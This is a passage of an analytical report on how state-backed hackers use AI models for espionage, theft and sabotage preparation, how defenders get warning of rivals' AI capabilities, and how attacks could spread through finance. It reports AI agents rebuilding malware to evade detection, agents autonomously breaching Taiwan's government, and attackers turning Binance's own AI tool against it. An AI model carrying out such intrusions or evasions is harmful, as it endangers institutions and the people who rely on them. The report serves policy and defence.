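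*An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) reports that some respected experts saw the campaign as a warning of what was coming, while others had questions about Anthropic's account. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical evidence that outsiders could use to check who was responsible. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues cyberattacks, more cautiously describes the group as having a "likely China nexus".

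Chinese hackers also use models from their own country. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, told Bloomberg that groups affiliated with the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began using DeepSeek and other open-weight models for routine work. One group used DeepSeek to write exploits, and another used it to map a company's internet domains. TeamT5 has scripts and logs from some of these operations, but it could not always identify the model. The doubling is hard to assess without the underlying counts, and other causes may have contributed.

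NDTV reports that the hackers preferred DeepSeek because it was cheap to run and had weak safeguards. TeamT5 had seen no attack that used Kimi K3, a stronger Chinese model, and thought it was too expensive for the hackers. A state's hackers may therefore not routinely use the best model available to them. When they run an open-weight model themselves, its developer cannot see what they are doing, whereas Anthropic could see hackers using its model in September 2025.

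Russia's known use of AI has centred on the war in Ukraine. Anthropic linked one operation to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments consider part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies and defence companies, and stole the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents rebuilt the malware until the product no longer detected it.

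There is less evidence on Iran. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) mentions Iranians who used a malicious browser extension to collect people's identities from social networks. This is an example of surveillance, so it reveals little about whether Iran would use AI for sabotage.

### Footholds for a future war

Spying and sabotage often require the same access. Someone who breaks into a power company to copy documents may later be able to use that access to cut off the electricity, so an intrusion alone may not reveal its purpose.

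In July 2026, AI agents attacked Taiwan's government. Over four days, they mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records, according to Lee. They then turned to the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. Information about Taiwan's energy supply could be useful for spying or for planning a blockade or an invasion, so it is hard to tell the attack's purpose from its targets.

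The Israeli security company Dream reconstructed the attack after finding the agents' working files. Up to eight agents had worked in parallel, using software that anyone can download, according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*. Dream could not identify which model the agents ran on. Neither Dream nor Taiwan has confirmed where the attackers came from, although experts suspect China.

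Accounts of the attack also differ on how much the agents did alone. Dream called it near-autonomous, but Taiwan's digital ministry found a mix of manual work and AI assistance, as Blanchard and Satter (2026) report in *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*. The security researcher Cris Thomas told them that a capable person had chosen the target and set the objective. Dream declined to share its data with Blanchard and Satter, so its account relies largely on its own analysis. Taiwan has reported no disruption.

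The evidence is stronger that China prepares for sabotage by other means. Taiwan's National Security Bureau reported that Chinese hackers had probed industrial control systems at energy companies and planted malware there, according to the Taipei Times (2026). The bureau also said hackers had timed some infrastructure attacks to coincide with Chinese military drills.

In February 2024, American security agencies said that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, had broken into communications, energy, transport and water systems. They judged that the group wanted to be able to disrupt these systems in a major crisis or war, and that it had kept its access to some victims' systems for at least five years. China denied involvement.

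A foothold of this kind is called an implant when the intruder leaves malware behind. The foothold brings in no money and may yield few secrets, but a government can keep it as an option until a war, even if it has not decided to use it.

Implants need upkeep, because the victim replaces machines, changes passwords and updates its security software. The Russian operation suggests that AI could reduce this work, since its AI agents repaired malware that had been detected without waiting for a person. A state could then maintain footholds in many more places with the same staff.

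### Would China attack a system it depends on?

The main reason to doubt that China would attack global finance is that the attack would hurt China too. China exports more goods than any other country and holds hundreds of billions of dollars in US government debt. If international payments stopped, Chinese exporters would go unpaid and Chinese banks would face losses on their foreign assets.

An attack on widely used software could also spread back to China and harm its own companies. In 2017, Russian military hackers released malware called NotPetya against Ukraine. It spread around the world and caused about $10 billion in damage, by a White House estimate. The victims included the Russian oil company Rosneft.

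The choice can be written as a comparison. An attack pays only if

G > D + R

where G is what the attacker gains, D is the additional damage to its own economy, and R is the cost of retaliation. In peacetime, China would gain little from breaking the payment system, while D and R would be large.

A war over Taiwan could change all three. G would rise if disorder in American finance delayed a military response or weakened public support for one. D would fall because sanctions and fighting would already have stopped much of China's trade, so a payment failure would add less to its losses. R would fall too if the United States was already doing most of what it could to retaliate.

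Even then, China might not choose to attack global finance. It would still want to trade with neutral countries, and attacks on ports, communications or military logistics might help its forces more directly. It could also attack only Taiwan's banks, which would do far less damage to its own economy. Economic dependence is a good reason to doubt that China would attack global finance in peacetime. It gives Taiwanese banks much less protection, and it hardly discourages espionage or planting implants, which do China little harm as long as nothing breaks.

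Sanctioned states have less to lose by disrupting Western banks. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves and cut several of its largest banks off from SWIFT, the main international system for payment messages. But Russia still needs foreign banks to receive payment for its oil, and an attack on a NATO member could lead to a wider war. Russia's best-known sabotage has been in Ukraine, where its military hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in December 2015.

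Iran provides a clearer precedent for an attack on banks. In 2016, the US Justice Department charged seven Iranians with flooding the websites of 46 companies with traffic between 2011 and 2013. Most of the companies were in finance, and hundreds of thousands of customers could not reach their accounts online. The accused worked for private companies that served the Iranian government. The attackers stole no money and destroyed no records, but the attacks show that a heavily sanctioned state may be willing to attack banks outside a full-scale war.

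### North Korea and the Binance theft

North Korea, by contrast, attacks financial companies for money. Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* reports that US officials consider these thefts a way of evading sanctions and a major source of funds for its weapons programmes. North Korea therefore has a reason to keep markets working, since stolen currency is worth little if nobody will buy it, but it has no similar reason to spare the company it robs.

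On 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack* (2026) reports that the FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean group that it also blames for stealing $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025. North Korea rejected the accusation. *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) quotes an analyst who estimated that the theft brought the country about as much in one evening as it had taken in over the previous six years combined.

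AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), a Reuters report on Binance's account of the attack, dates its start to June, when an employee downloaded software that the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the hackers had learned who worked on its digital wallets. In September they compromised a second engineer through a fake job interview. On 20 October they used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to reach two more machines. Nine days later they spent nearly four hours moving the money. Binance froze about $2.85 billion in assets and promised to repay its customers.

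Experts disagree about how much AI helped. Some told Bloomberg that the precision of recent North Korean thefts suggests hackers used AI to research targets, find weaknesses and deceive employees. Constantin notes that nobody has confirmed this. Ori Segal, who runs a security company, took the opposite view in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. Segal listed the steps of the attack and said "none of it required a model". In Segal's view, what was new was that the attackers used one of the victim's own AI tools.

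Other details do not show whether the hackers used AI. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Binance said its security software had failed to detect the malware. But skilled people can write such malware without AI. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the hackers then moved the money through thousands of seemingly automated transactions, but ordinary programs can do that too.

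Segal makes the stronger argument about what the theft required. The hackers may still have used AI to save time, but nothing in Binance's account suggests that they needed a model comparable to Mythos Preview, so keeping such a model from North Korea might not have prevented the theft. The theft also combined the two dangers that people raised in April, since an outside attacker used AI that the victim had installed.

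A better model could help the same group attempt more thefts. Binance said it had blocked 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026. If AI let the group double its serious attempts without lowering their quality, about twice as many should succeed, unless defences also improved.

### What a stronger model adds for skilled hackers

A state with good hackers already knows how to break into networks. So far, AI seems mostly to have let those hackers work faster, cover more targets and spend less. The Next Web reports that the September cases included break-ins that took two to three hours and single operators who handled dozens of victims at once. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, similarly said that AI has made surveillance cheaper for governments without changing whom they target.

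Trend Micro's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) describes a China-aligned group that used AI to adapt an already public exploit for large-scale automated scanning. This let the group try the exploit on far more websites.

None of the hacking cases in Anthropic's September report involved a Mythos-class model, and TeamT5's findings came out before Z.ai released GLM-5.3's parameters. These cases therefore show what weaker models added, and may understate what a comparable model would do, particularly in building exploits. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking hacker who let DeepSeek search for targets and start attacks without supervision, but the confirmed damage came from the hacker's manual work. A model that could reliably build and use exploits would take over more of that work.

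Such a model would also change how states use their best exploits. Each use can reveal the flaw to defenders, so a careful state saves these exploits for important targets. It would have less reason to do so if it could easily replace them. The group that included the Hunan students used Claude to search network equipment for flaws. One of its automated searches produced more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in a month, using models weaker than Mythos Preview.

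There is less evidence for entirely new kinds of attack. Sabotage of industrial equipment is a plausible candidate, because it requires knowledge of specialised machines as well as access to the network. The newer version of Mythos Preview sometimes took over the British institute's simulated industrial network, though the network had no active defenders. But states such as Russia have already carried out sabotage without AI, so a model would mainly give them more targets to choose from and reduce the number of specialists they need.

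For a small bank or a local water company, attackers' easier access to exploits and expertise could matter more than a new kind of attack. A foreign intelligence service may never have thought such a target worth a rare exploit or a specialist's time, but it could change its mind when both become easy to get.

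## What warning is, and how much a rival would give

A small bank or water company can prepare for better-equipped attackers only if it hears about them in time. The officials in April doubted it would get that warning, because they expected a company in a hostile country to keep quiet about what it had built.

Defenders' options depend on whether they learn that a capability is coming, that a rival has it, or that someone is using it against them. A bank that expects cheap exploits within months can replace old software and practise installing security updates faster. If it learns that a rival already has the capability, it can still install the most urgent updates and watch its networks more closely. Once an attack has begun, it can only try to limit the damage, for example by disconnecting machines and changing passwords.

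| What defenders learn | Where the news can come from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A capability is coming | The leading developer's announcements, research papers, forecasts | Gives no date |
| A rival has it | The rival's own statement, a public release, outside tests, intelligence | Misses models that nobody shows or sells |
| An attack is under way | Malware, network logs, AI companies' reports about their users | Comes late and seldom identifies the model |

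The "heads up" officials did not expect is news that a rival has the capability. Not having that news matters less if defenders already know the capability is coming.

### The leader's announcement is the first warning

As long as American developers lead, defenders can learn from their announcements what Chinese developers will soon be able to do. Anthropic published Mythos Preview's results on 7 April, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Anyone who took Anthropic's results as a forecast of what Chinese companies would build had 129 days' notice, without any help from Z.ai. Bessent and Powell treated the results as such a warning when they called in the banks on the day of Anthropic's announcement, even though the officials worried that nobody would warn them.

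The time between defenders learning that a capability exists and its reaching hostile hands is the preparation window. If a hostile developer builds the capability for itself,

preparation window = true lag − time the leader kept the capability private

Suppose a Chinese company gets a capability five months after an American one. If the American company announces the capability after two months, defenders have three months to prepare. If it says nothing for five months, they have none.

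Defenders also get no such warning if the rival is ahead, because nobody else has shown the capability in public. In published tests of how well models build exploits, Chinese models have trailed the best American ones. Defenders therefore did not face this problem in 2026 with the capability that alarmed the officials, but they could later.

A rival may also develop something that the leader has not tried. The Chinese security company 360 planned to make up for weaker models by building better tools around them, and tests of the models alone would reveal little about how well the whole system worked. A military unit could train a model on one make of industrial controller that American developers have no reason to study, and nothing Anthropic published in April would have prepared the controller's owners for such a model.

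The leader may stay silent for commercial reasons, or because its government wants to use the capability before anyone repairs the flaws. The newsletter ChinaTalk argues in *China's Mythos Moment* that Mythos drove the White House to create what amounts to an involuntary licensing system for frontier models. A government that approves models before release could also ask a developer to keep quiet about one. But several American companies are near the frontier, and OpenAI began selling GPT-5.5 within weeks of Anthropic's announcement, so defenders would have learned of the capability in the spring even if Anthropic had said nothing.

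Announcing a capability also tells rivals what to aim for. This drawback is probably smaller when other developers are about to reach the capability anyway.

### What Z.ai told the world

The closest case to the officials' scenario came in August, when the Chinese company Z.ai built GLM-5.3, a model comparable to Mythos Preview at building exploits for known flaws. Z.ai publicly announced the model, published its scores on tests of finding and exploiting flaws, and said it would wait two weeks before releasing the parameters. Its cofounder Jie Tang had predicted in June that China would have a model on a par with Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk.

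Axios reports that on the same day, the company opened a website listing more than 2,400 flaws its models had found, over 1,000 of which it rated critical or high. Some were in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying an open release.

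So the prediction that such a company "would not tell anyone first" was wrong in this case. But while two weeks' notice is enough to install existing fixes, it is too short to replace an old banking system or fix thousands of newly found flaws. The delay was also only slightly longer than the eleven days that Moonshot AI took, without any such alarm, between releasing Kimi K3 on 16 July and uploading its parameters on 27 July (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*).

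Z.ai used the fortnight for safety tests with vetted partners, and then anyone could download the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Under the licence terms in *GLM-5.3*, only companies with annual revenue above $10 billion need a security review, and only if they want to offer the model to others as a service. That condition might restrain a large cloud provider, but it doesn't apply to a hacking unit that runs its own copy.

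Z.ai could hardly have warned people much earlier, because the model's gains surprised it too. It had deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, but it had not intended the model to more than double its predecessor's score on ExploitBench, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A developer cannot announce an unexpected capability until it has run its own tests, and by then the model exists and someone could steal it.

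People can also use a model without knowing who made it. In August, an anonymous model called Ox Alpha became popular on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many developers' models. Z.ai later confirmed that it was GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller relative of GLM-5.3. Until then, outsiders could measure what Ox Alpha did but could only guess which company or country had built it.

### A surprise after two months of public notice

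A rival's openness helps only if people pay attention. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best at the time, and published its parameters and a paper on how it was made. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then, as investors suddenly began to doubt that strong models needed so many expensive chips.

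DeepSeek had hidden very little. It had put a preview of R1 online in November 2024. In late December it published V3, the base model for R1, with a technical report that put the cost of the final training run at under $6 million. OpenAI, then the leader, had also given warning in September by releasing o1-preview, its first reasoning model, four months before R1. Anyone following the field closely could have expected something like R1, but investors didn't react until a week after its release.

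Roberta Wohlstetter explained this kind of failure in *Pearl Harbor* (1962), a study of the Japanese attack on the American fleet in December 1941. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, including one from September that asked the consulate in Honolulu to report which ships lay in which part of the harbour. That clue looks obvious in hindsight, but Japanese agents were also reporting on ships in other ports, and officials had many signs pointing to an attack in Southeast Asia. Wohlstetter calls the useful clues signals and the rest noise, and argues that the Americans had plenty of signals but could not pick them out until the attack had shown which clues mattered.

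Washington sent its commanders in Hawaii a warning of war ten days before the attack on Pearl Harbor. The army's commander thought the danger was sabotage, so he had his aircraft parked close together where guards could watch them, which made them easy for Japanese pilots to destroy. By the definition used here, the message barely counts as a warning, because it arrived in time but was not specific enough to make him do the right thing.

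Richard Betts, in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), doubts that collecting more information would solve the problem. He argues that in the best-known intelligence failures, the leaders who received the information made the crucial mistakes most often, and the people who gathered it seldom did. Leaders have reasons to hesitate, because preparing for an attack is expensive and most alarms are false. Israel put its forces on alert in the spring of 1973, when Egypt seemed to be preparing for war, and no attack came. When Egypt attacked in October, Israel mobilised too late. Raising the alarm on weaker evidence would give warning of more real attacks, but it would also produce more false alarms, which would teach leaders to ignore warnings.

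A bank's head of security faced something similar in the summer of 2026. In June, 360 said it had built its own version of Mythos but offered little proof. In July, Kimi K3 drew attention, and then government testers found that it never built a complete exploit on ExploitBench. Someone who discounted the third announcement, in August, would have had good reason to, but would have been wrong. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* still cites the Kimi K3 result as a sign that the threat may be smaller than the alarm suggests, but a test of one company's model is weak evidence about another company's.

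### The bomb that came four years early

The Soviet Union's first atomic bomb is a better example of the silence that the officials feared. The United States had shown in 1945 that such a bomb was possible, so everyone knew that the Soviet Union would try to build one, but not when it would succeed. In July 1949, American intelligence gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. The Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949 and did not announce it. On 20 September, three weeks after the test, the CIA repeated the old estimate in a memorandum.

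The leader's disclosure had been a warning that a Soviet bomb was coming, but the date could not be predicted from it. The estimate implied a lag of eight years, but the actual lag was about four. Analysts had relied heavily on guesses about how much uranium the Soviet Union could obtain, and did not know how much its spies had learned from the American bomb project. Someone estimating China's lag today could make the same mistakes by counting chips and underestimating what Chinese developers learn from American models.

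A rival's own statements were little help. In November 1947, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, declared that the secret of the atomic bomb no longer existed. The Soviet Union did not test a bomb for almost two more years, so he was at least exaggerating. A government or company that benefits from looking strong may make such a claim whether or not it is true, so defenders learned little from 360's claim to have its own Mythos.

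The Americans learned of the test because an air force plane collected radioactive dust over the North Pacific five days later. President Truman announced the discovery on 23 September. Training a model releases nothing that an aircraft could collect. The first physical evidence of a secret hacking model might be an attack, and even the attack might not reveal that the hackers had used a model.

### What outsiders can see of a secret programme

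A government that wants to build a frontier model in secret still needs chips, electricity, buildings and skilled people, and foreign intelligence services can look for all four. They can track chip sales and smuggling, and use satellite photographs of construction sites, cooling equipment and power lines to estimate how much electricity a data centre uses. They can also intercept communications, recruit informants and notice when well-known researchers disappear from public life.

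A halt in a rival's scientific publications can be a warning. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. A similar halt would be harder to notice in AI, since many companies already keep their methods secret for commercial reasons.

None of this shows what a model can do. A satellite can show that a data centre is running, but its chips could be training a hacking model, helping students with homework or making videos. As ChinaTalk points out, nobody outside can tell which chips are in a building or how heavily their owner uses them. Even estimates of national totals differ by enough that many secret projects could go unnoticed. According to Cheung and Wang, DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that China had 5% of America's computing power,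 whereas the shares of the world total given earlier, 14% for China and 74% for America, imply about 19%.

A hacking model may also need very little of this equipment. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia chips. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server and the cooling, they would draw about 3 megawatts. The largest AI data centres draw hundreds of times as much. Frontier models have grown since then, but a secret project could start from a model that is already public. A military unit could download GLM-5.2 and, as Z.ai did, improve it through post-training. It could do this in an existing data centre, so there would be no new building for a satellite to find.

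Analysts can identify the right site in photographs and still draw the wrong conclusion. In August 1964, American analysts concluded from satellite images that a site in western China was ready, or nearly ready, for a nuclear test. They still thought a test before the end of the year was unlikely, because they did not believe China had enough material for a bomb. China tested one that October, using enriched uranium instead of the plutonium the analysts had expected.

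A secret laboratory's researchers would be harder to hide than its computers. ChinaTalk notes that China has few star AI researchers, that they form a tightly knit circle and that many have lived abroad. The laboratory would have to take some of them from companies whose customers and competitors would notice they had left. For that reason, ChinaTalk contributor Irene Zhang expects that Beijing would partly absorb an existing company instead of building a new laboratory. The researchers would then keep the same employer, and outsiders would have less to notice.

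A simple calculation shows how much such signs are worth. If p is the probability of a secret programme before anyone sees the sign, h the chance of seeing the sign if there is a programme, and f the chance of seeing it if there is none, the probability after seeing it is

p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

ChinaTalk's contributors put the chance of a secret Chinese Mythos at between 10% and 45%. Suppose a sign such as unusual chip purchases would appear in 90% of secret programmes and in 20% of cases without one. Seeing it would raise the 10% to 33% and the 45% to 79%. The sign is weaker evidence when more companies are buying chips and building data centres. If it appeared in 80% of cases without a secret programme, seeing it would raise the 10% only to 11% and the 45% only to 48%.

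### Would states see enough to deter each other?

Some proposals for keeping the peace depend on states being able to see each other's AI projects. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state close to building AI far more capable than people would frighten its rivals into sabotaging the project, by hacking it or even bombing its data centres. They argue that this threat would deter states from bidding for dominance, and call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It works only if rivals can find the project and judge its progress before it succeeds.

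Jason Ross Arnold disputes that assumption in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), arguing that a rival's progress is harder to observe reliably than it implies. Chips and data centres are poor measures of progress, because a better method can get much more out of the same hardware. A state that misjudged a rival's progress might attack a harmless project or leave a dangerous one alone.

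However, spies have more ways into AI companies than into weapons laboratories, because the companies employ many people, depend on outside suppliers and guard their secrets less tightly. Chinese policy discussions also leak. According to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), three people told Reuters in July about confidential meetings that Chinese officials had held with AI companies within about the past month. The meetings included talk of models that the companies had not yet released. But the sources described a possible policy and revealed nothing about what any unreleased model could do, which is what a defender would most want to know.

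Some of the best evidence about Chinese developers comes from American companies' records. Before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, it collected solutions to hacking exercises from American models, which Anthropic later found in its logs. Someone who spots such requests as they arrive can infer what the developer is training its next model to do. Anthropic published its findings in September, after the model's release, so the public got no advance notice. If Washington stops distillation, it will also lose this source of warning.

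*Superintelligence Strategy* is about enormous projects that could upset the balance of power between states. Its assumption is most plausible for such projects, since a project that needs as much electricity as a city is hard to hide. The assumption is least plausible for a model that does only what Mythos Preview did in April.

### Three ways a Chinese Mythos could arrive

In July, ChinaTalk set out three scenarios for when a Chinese developer matches Mythos, using an imaginary Z.ai model called GLM 6. Four of its contributors estimated the odds of each.

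| Scenario | What outsiders would learn | Contributors' odds |
|---|---|---|
| The developer releases the model with little interference | Nearly everything, once they test it | 20% to 45% |
| Ministries get the model first, then trusted companies, then the public in weakened form | That it exists, and later what the weakened version can do | 25% to 65% |
| The state keeps the model inside laboratories and ministries | Rumours | 10% to 45% |

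In the ChinaTalk scenario that resembles Project Glasswing, the regulator announces the programme publicly and state companies use the model to repair their systems. Meanwhile, China's Ministry of State Security searches for exploits to use abroad. The announcement would give foreign banks their "heads up", but only after Chinese intelligence had the model.

In the secret scenario, outsiders learn of the model only through its effects. Hackers avoid the United States, where defenders have had Mythos for months, and go after less prepared countries. European chip suppliers report more attacks but cannot say why. A rise in attacks could have many causes, so outsiders would probably take months to connect it with a new model.

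GLM-5.3, the first Chinese model to match Mythos Preview at building exploits for known flaws, arrived a month later. Its release was closest to the open-release scenario, although access was restricted for the first two weeks. That counts against the view that Beijing would keep such a model secret as soon as one appeared, but it is weaker evidence about the next one. Zhang, who gave the secret scenario 45%, thinks it the most likely "even though we won't find out". The release of GLM-5.3 cannot prove her wrong, because a secret model could exist alongside it.

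### How Beijing could narrow the view

Chinese developers publish their models because it has been good business. A Z.ai executive quoted by Cheung and Wang said that Z.ai's leaders kept its main model closed in 2024, but that DeepSeek's success with R1 changed their minds. He added that American customers would not trust a Chinese company's online service, so Z.ai had to publish its models to enter that market. Publishing also suits the government, because its ministries, banks and armed forces can run a published model offline on secret data, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to it.

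The reasons for open release could weaken. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has kept Qwen 3 Max closed to sell access. ChinaTalk expects security officials to become less willing to allow open release as models get better at hacking, because Beijing gains only diffuse goodwill from it and does not want to give hacking tools to its enemies.

Chinese lawyers and officials have been discussing limits on AI models since at least May. At a roundtable held by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed that developers register basic open models, submit frontier ones to security assessment and export controls, and in principle not publish those that bear on national security. Over the following weeks, the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to the most advanced models,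 both open and closed, according to The Straits Times. Officials also discussed making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law, which could deter thieves as well as people like those who told Reuters about the meetings.

On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Companies could not export technology for generating malicious code with AI, and would need permission to export technology for AI-assisted vulnerability searches, according to the ministry's questions and answers in 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The ministry said, much as American officials had said about Mythos, that malicious-code technology could be used to attack critical infrastructure and might reach hostile groups.

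The draft is milder than the July discussions suggested. Companies that publish AI technology as open source would get automatic licences, and the controls would not cover technology that is already public. Foreigners could still use restricted models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). But installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's own computers would count as exporting technology, as the ministry explains in 第一财经's *商务部：有关措施正式实施后 绝大部分人工智能技术仍可以自由出口* (2026).

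PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) reports that the controls could apply to models with at least 2 trillion parameters or with certain world-leading capabilities. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are above that size. GLM-5.3 has only 753 billion parameters but is much better than either at building exploits. The draft names no models, so whether it covers GLM-5.3 would depend largely on how officials classify a general-purpose model that is skilled at hacking.

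For now, the procedure seems to be quick. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), companies have had to register certain technology exports since the day of the proposal, and on 22 October an account linked to China's state broadcaster said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing. Registration gives Beijing, but not foreign defenders, advance notice of a release and a chance to stop it. In September, Washington and Beijing set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, but a new model does not count as one.

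In July, Beijing was considering going further by blocking foreign downloads while allowing online access, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. Outsiders could then still run some tests, but they would see less than they do now. Moonshot AI's hosting limited what the British and American testers could do with Kimi K3 before its parameters came out, and a developer can change an online model or add filters without telling anyone. If Beijing allowed no foreign access, outside testing would end.

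When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, testers in several countries could measure it, but Russia, Iran, North Korea and any criminal with a suitable server could also run it. A model that Beijing kept at home would be harder to measure, but far fewer people would have it. A bank mainly worried about criminals might well prefer that, while a Taiwanese power company mainly worried about the Chinese state would not.

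### Traces of an attack

If every earlier warning fails, defenders must rely on noticing the attack itself, which is often hidden among a huge number of other attempts. Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted 2.63 million attempted intrusions a day against government networks in 2025. Lee heard the 2024 figure of 2.4 million in almost every meeting on a visit to Taiwan in July, and nobody seemed alarmed by it. The AI agents that attacked Taiwan's government that month worked for four days. At the 2025 rate, about 10 million other attempts would have arrived in that time.

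Public warnings usually come after the damage. Dream's account of the Taiwan attack appeared in mid-August, about six weeks after the agents had finished. In September 2025, Anthropic detected the Chinese espionage campaign that used Claude and published its findings in November. Such reports can still protect later targets if the hackers reuse the same methods.

They also depend on a company being able to see what its users do. Lee argues that attacks using Chinese models are harder to trace and stop because American providers report criminal misuse and the developers of Chinese models do not. Part of the difference is a choice, since DeepSeek and Z.ai also run online services and could report misuse of them. The rest comes from open weights, which no developer, Chinese or American, can monitor once someone has downloaded them.

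Investigators may therefore find the break-in but never learn which model carried it out, as in the Taiwan case. If defenders cannot tell whether an attack came from a new model, an old one or a skilled person, they cannot tell whether a rival has just gained a capability.

The US Justice Department was able to shut down the conventional scanning platform in August because the platform's machines reported to central web domains, which the department could seize. A group that runs a downloaded model on its own servers doesn't depend on such domains, and it has no account for the developer to close.

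## What such a model could do to finance and other critical systems

If defenders miss every warning and a hostile state uses a comparable model to attack a bank, the most likely result is an expensive problem for that bank, not a financial crisis. In a financial crisis, so many people and firms lose trust in banks, or access to their money, that payments and lending largely stop. No known cyberattack has caused one. To do so, an attack would have to get past several safeguards, some of which have nothing to do with computers.

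### From a software flaw to a bank run

The trouble would probably start in software that many banks share. Banks run their programs on the same few operating systems, rent computers from the same few cloud companies and use much of the same open-source code. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an IMF paper, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) argue that the main danger from AI is scale. A model makes it quicker to find a flaw in shared software and exploit it against many firms at once, even if the type of attack is familiar.

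Banks are much more likely to fail together if they depend on the same supplier. Suppose each of five large banks has a 2% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail that year is 0.02⁵, or about one in 300 million. If all five also depend on a supplier that has a 0.5% chance of failing and causing them all to fail, the chance is at least one in 200. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) reports that in August Andrew Bailey asked firms to prepare for this kind of failure, "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms".

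Ideally, the supplier repairs the flaw before attackers can use it. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, report that in more than 70% of known cases of exploitation in 2026, suppliers had almost no time to repair the flaw. The share was less than half as large in 2021, when suppliers typically had close to 300 days. Without a repair, a bank can still disconnect the vulnerable machines, but taking its payment system offline stops its payments. Morina (2026), in *Central banks monitoring global cyber security threat*, reports that in October security agencies urged organisations to install updates immediately or take systems offline.

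An intruder who gets into one employee's computer still has to reach the systems that hold customers' accounts, and banks put barriers between the two. If the intruder gets through and shuts those systems down, the bank can switch to a second data centre or restore its records from backups. But the second data centre often runs the same software, so the same exploit may work there. An intruder who has been quietly changing records for weeks will also have corrupted the recent backups. To guard against this, many American banks store a daily copy of customer accounts, cut off from their networks, through an industry scheme called Sheltered Harbor.

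Altering a bank's records is worse than stopping its computers, because the bank can no longer find out who owns what just by restarting them. It must first compare its records with those of its customers and other banks to find out which entries are true, and until then it cannot safely pay anyone.

An attack on one bank soon affects others. Thomas Eisenbach, Anna Kovner and Michael Junho Lee modelled this with American payment data in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (2022). In their scenario, a large bank can receive payments but cannot send any, so money builds up there and other banks run short. They estimate that an attack on any one of the five most active US banks would affect 38% of the network on average. If other banks then held back payments as a precaution, the missing payments could exceed two and a half times the country's daily economic output.

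Central banks can limit this by lending to banks that run short and keeping payment systems open late, and staff can send the most urgent payments by hand. In February 2025, a hardware fault stopped the euro area's main settlement systems for much of a day. Some pensions and salaries arrived late, but no crisis followed.

A cyberattack could frighten people into withdrawing their money, and fear can spread faster than a technical fault. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank customers who were worried about its losses on bonds withdrew $42 billion in a day, about a quarter of its deposits, and tried to take out about $100 billion more the next morning. Deposit insurance gives most ordinary customers little reason to join a run, and stock exchanges can suspend trading while investors calm down. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 damaged offices and communications in New York's financial district,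 the stock exchanges stayed closed for the rest of the week. The Federal Reserve lent banks about $45 billion on 12 September, compared with well under $1 billion on a normal day.

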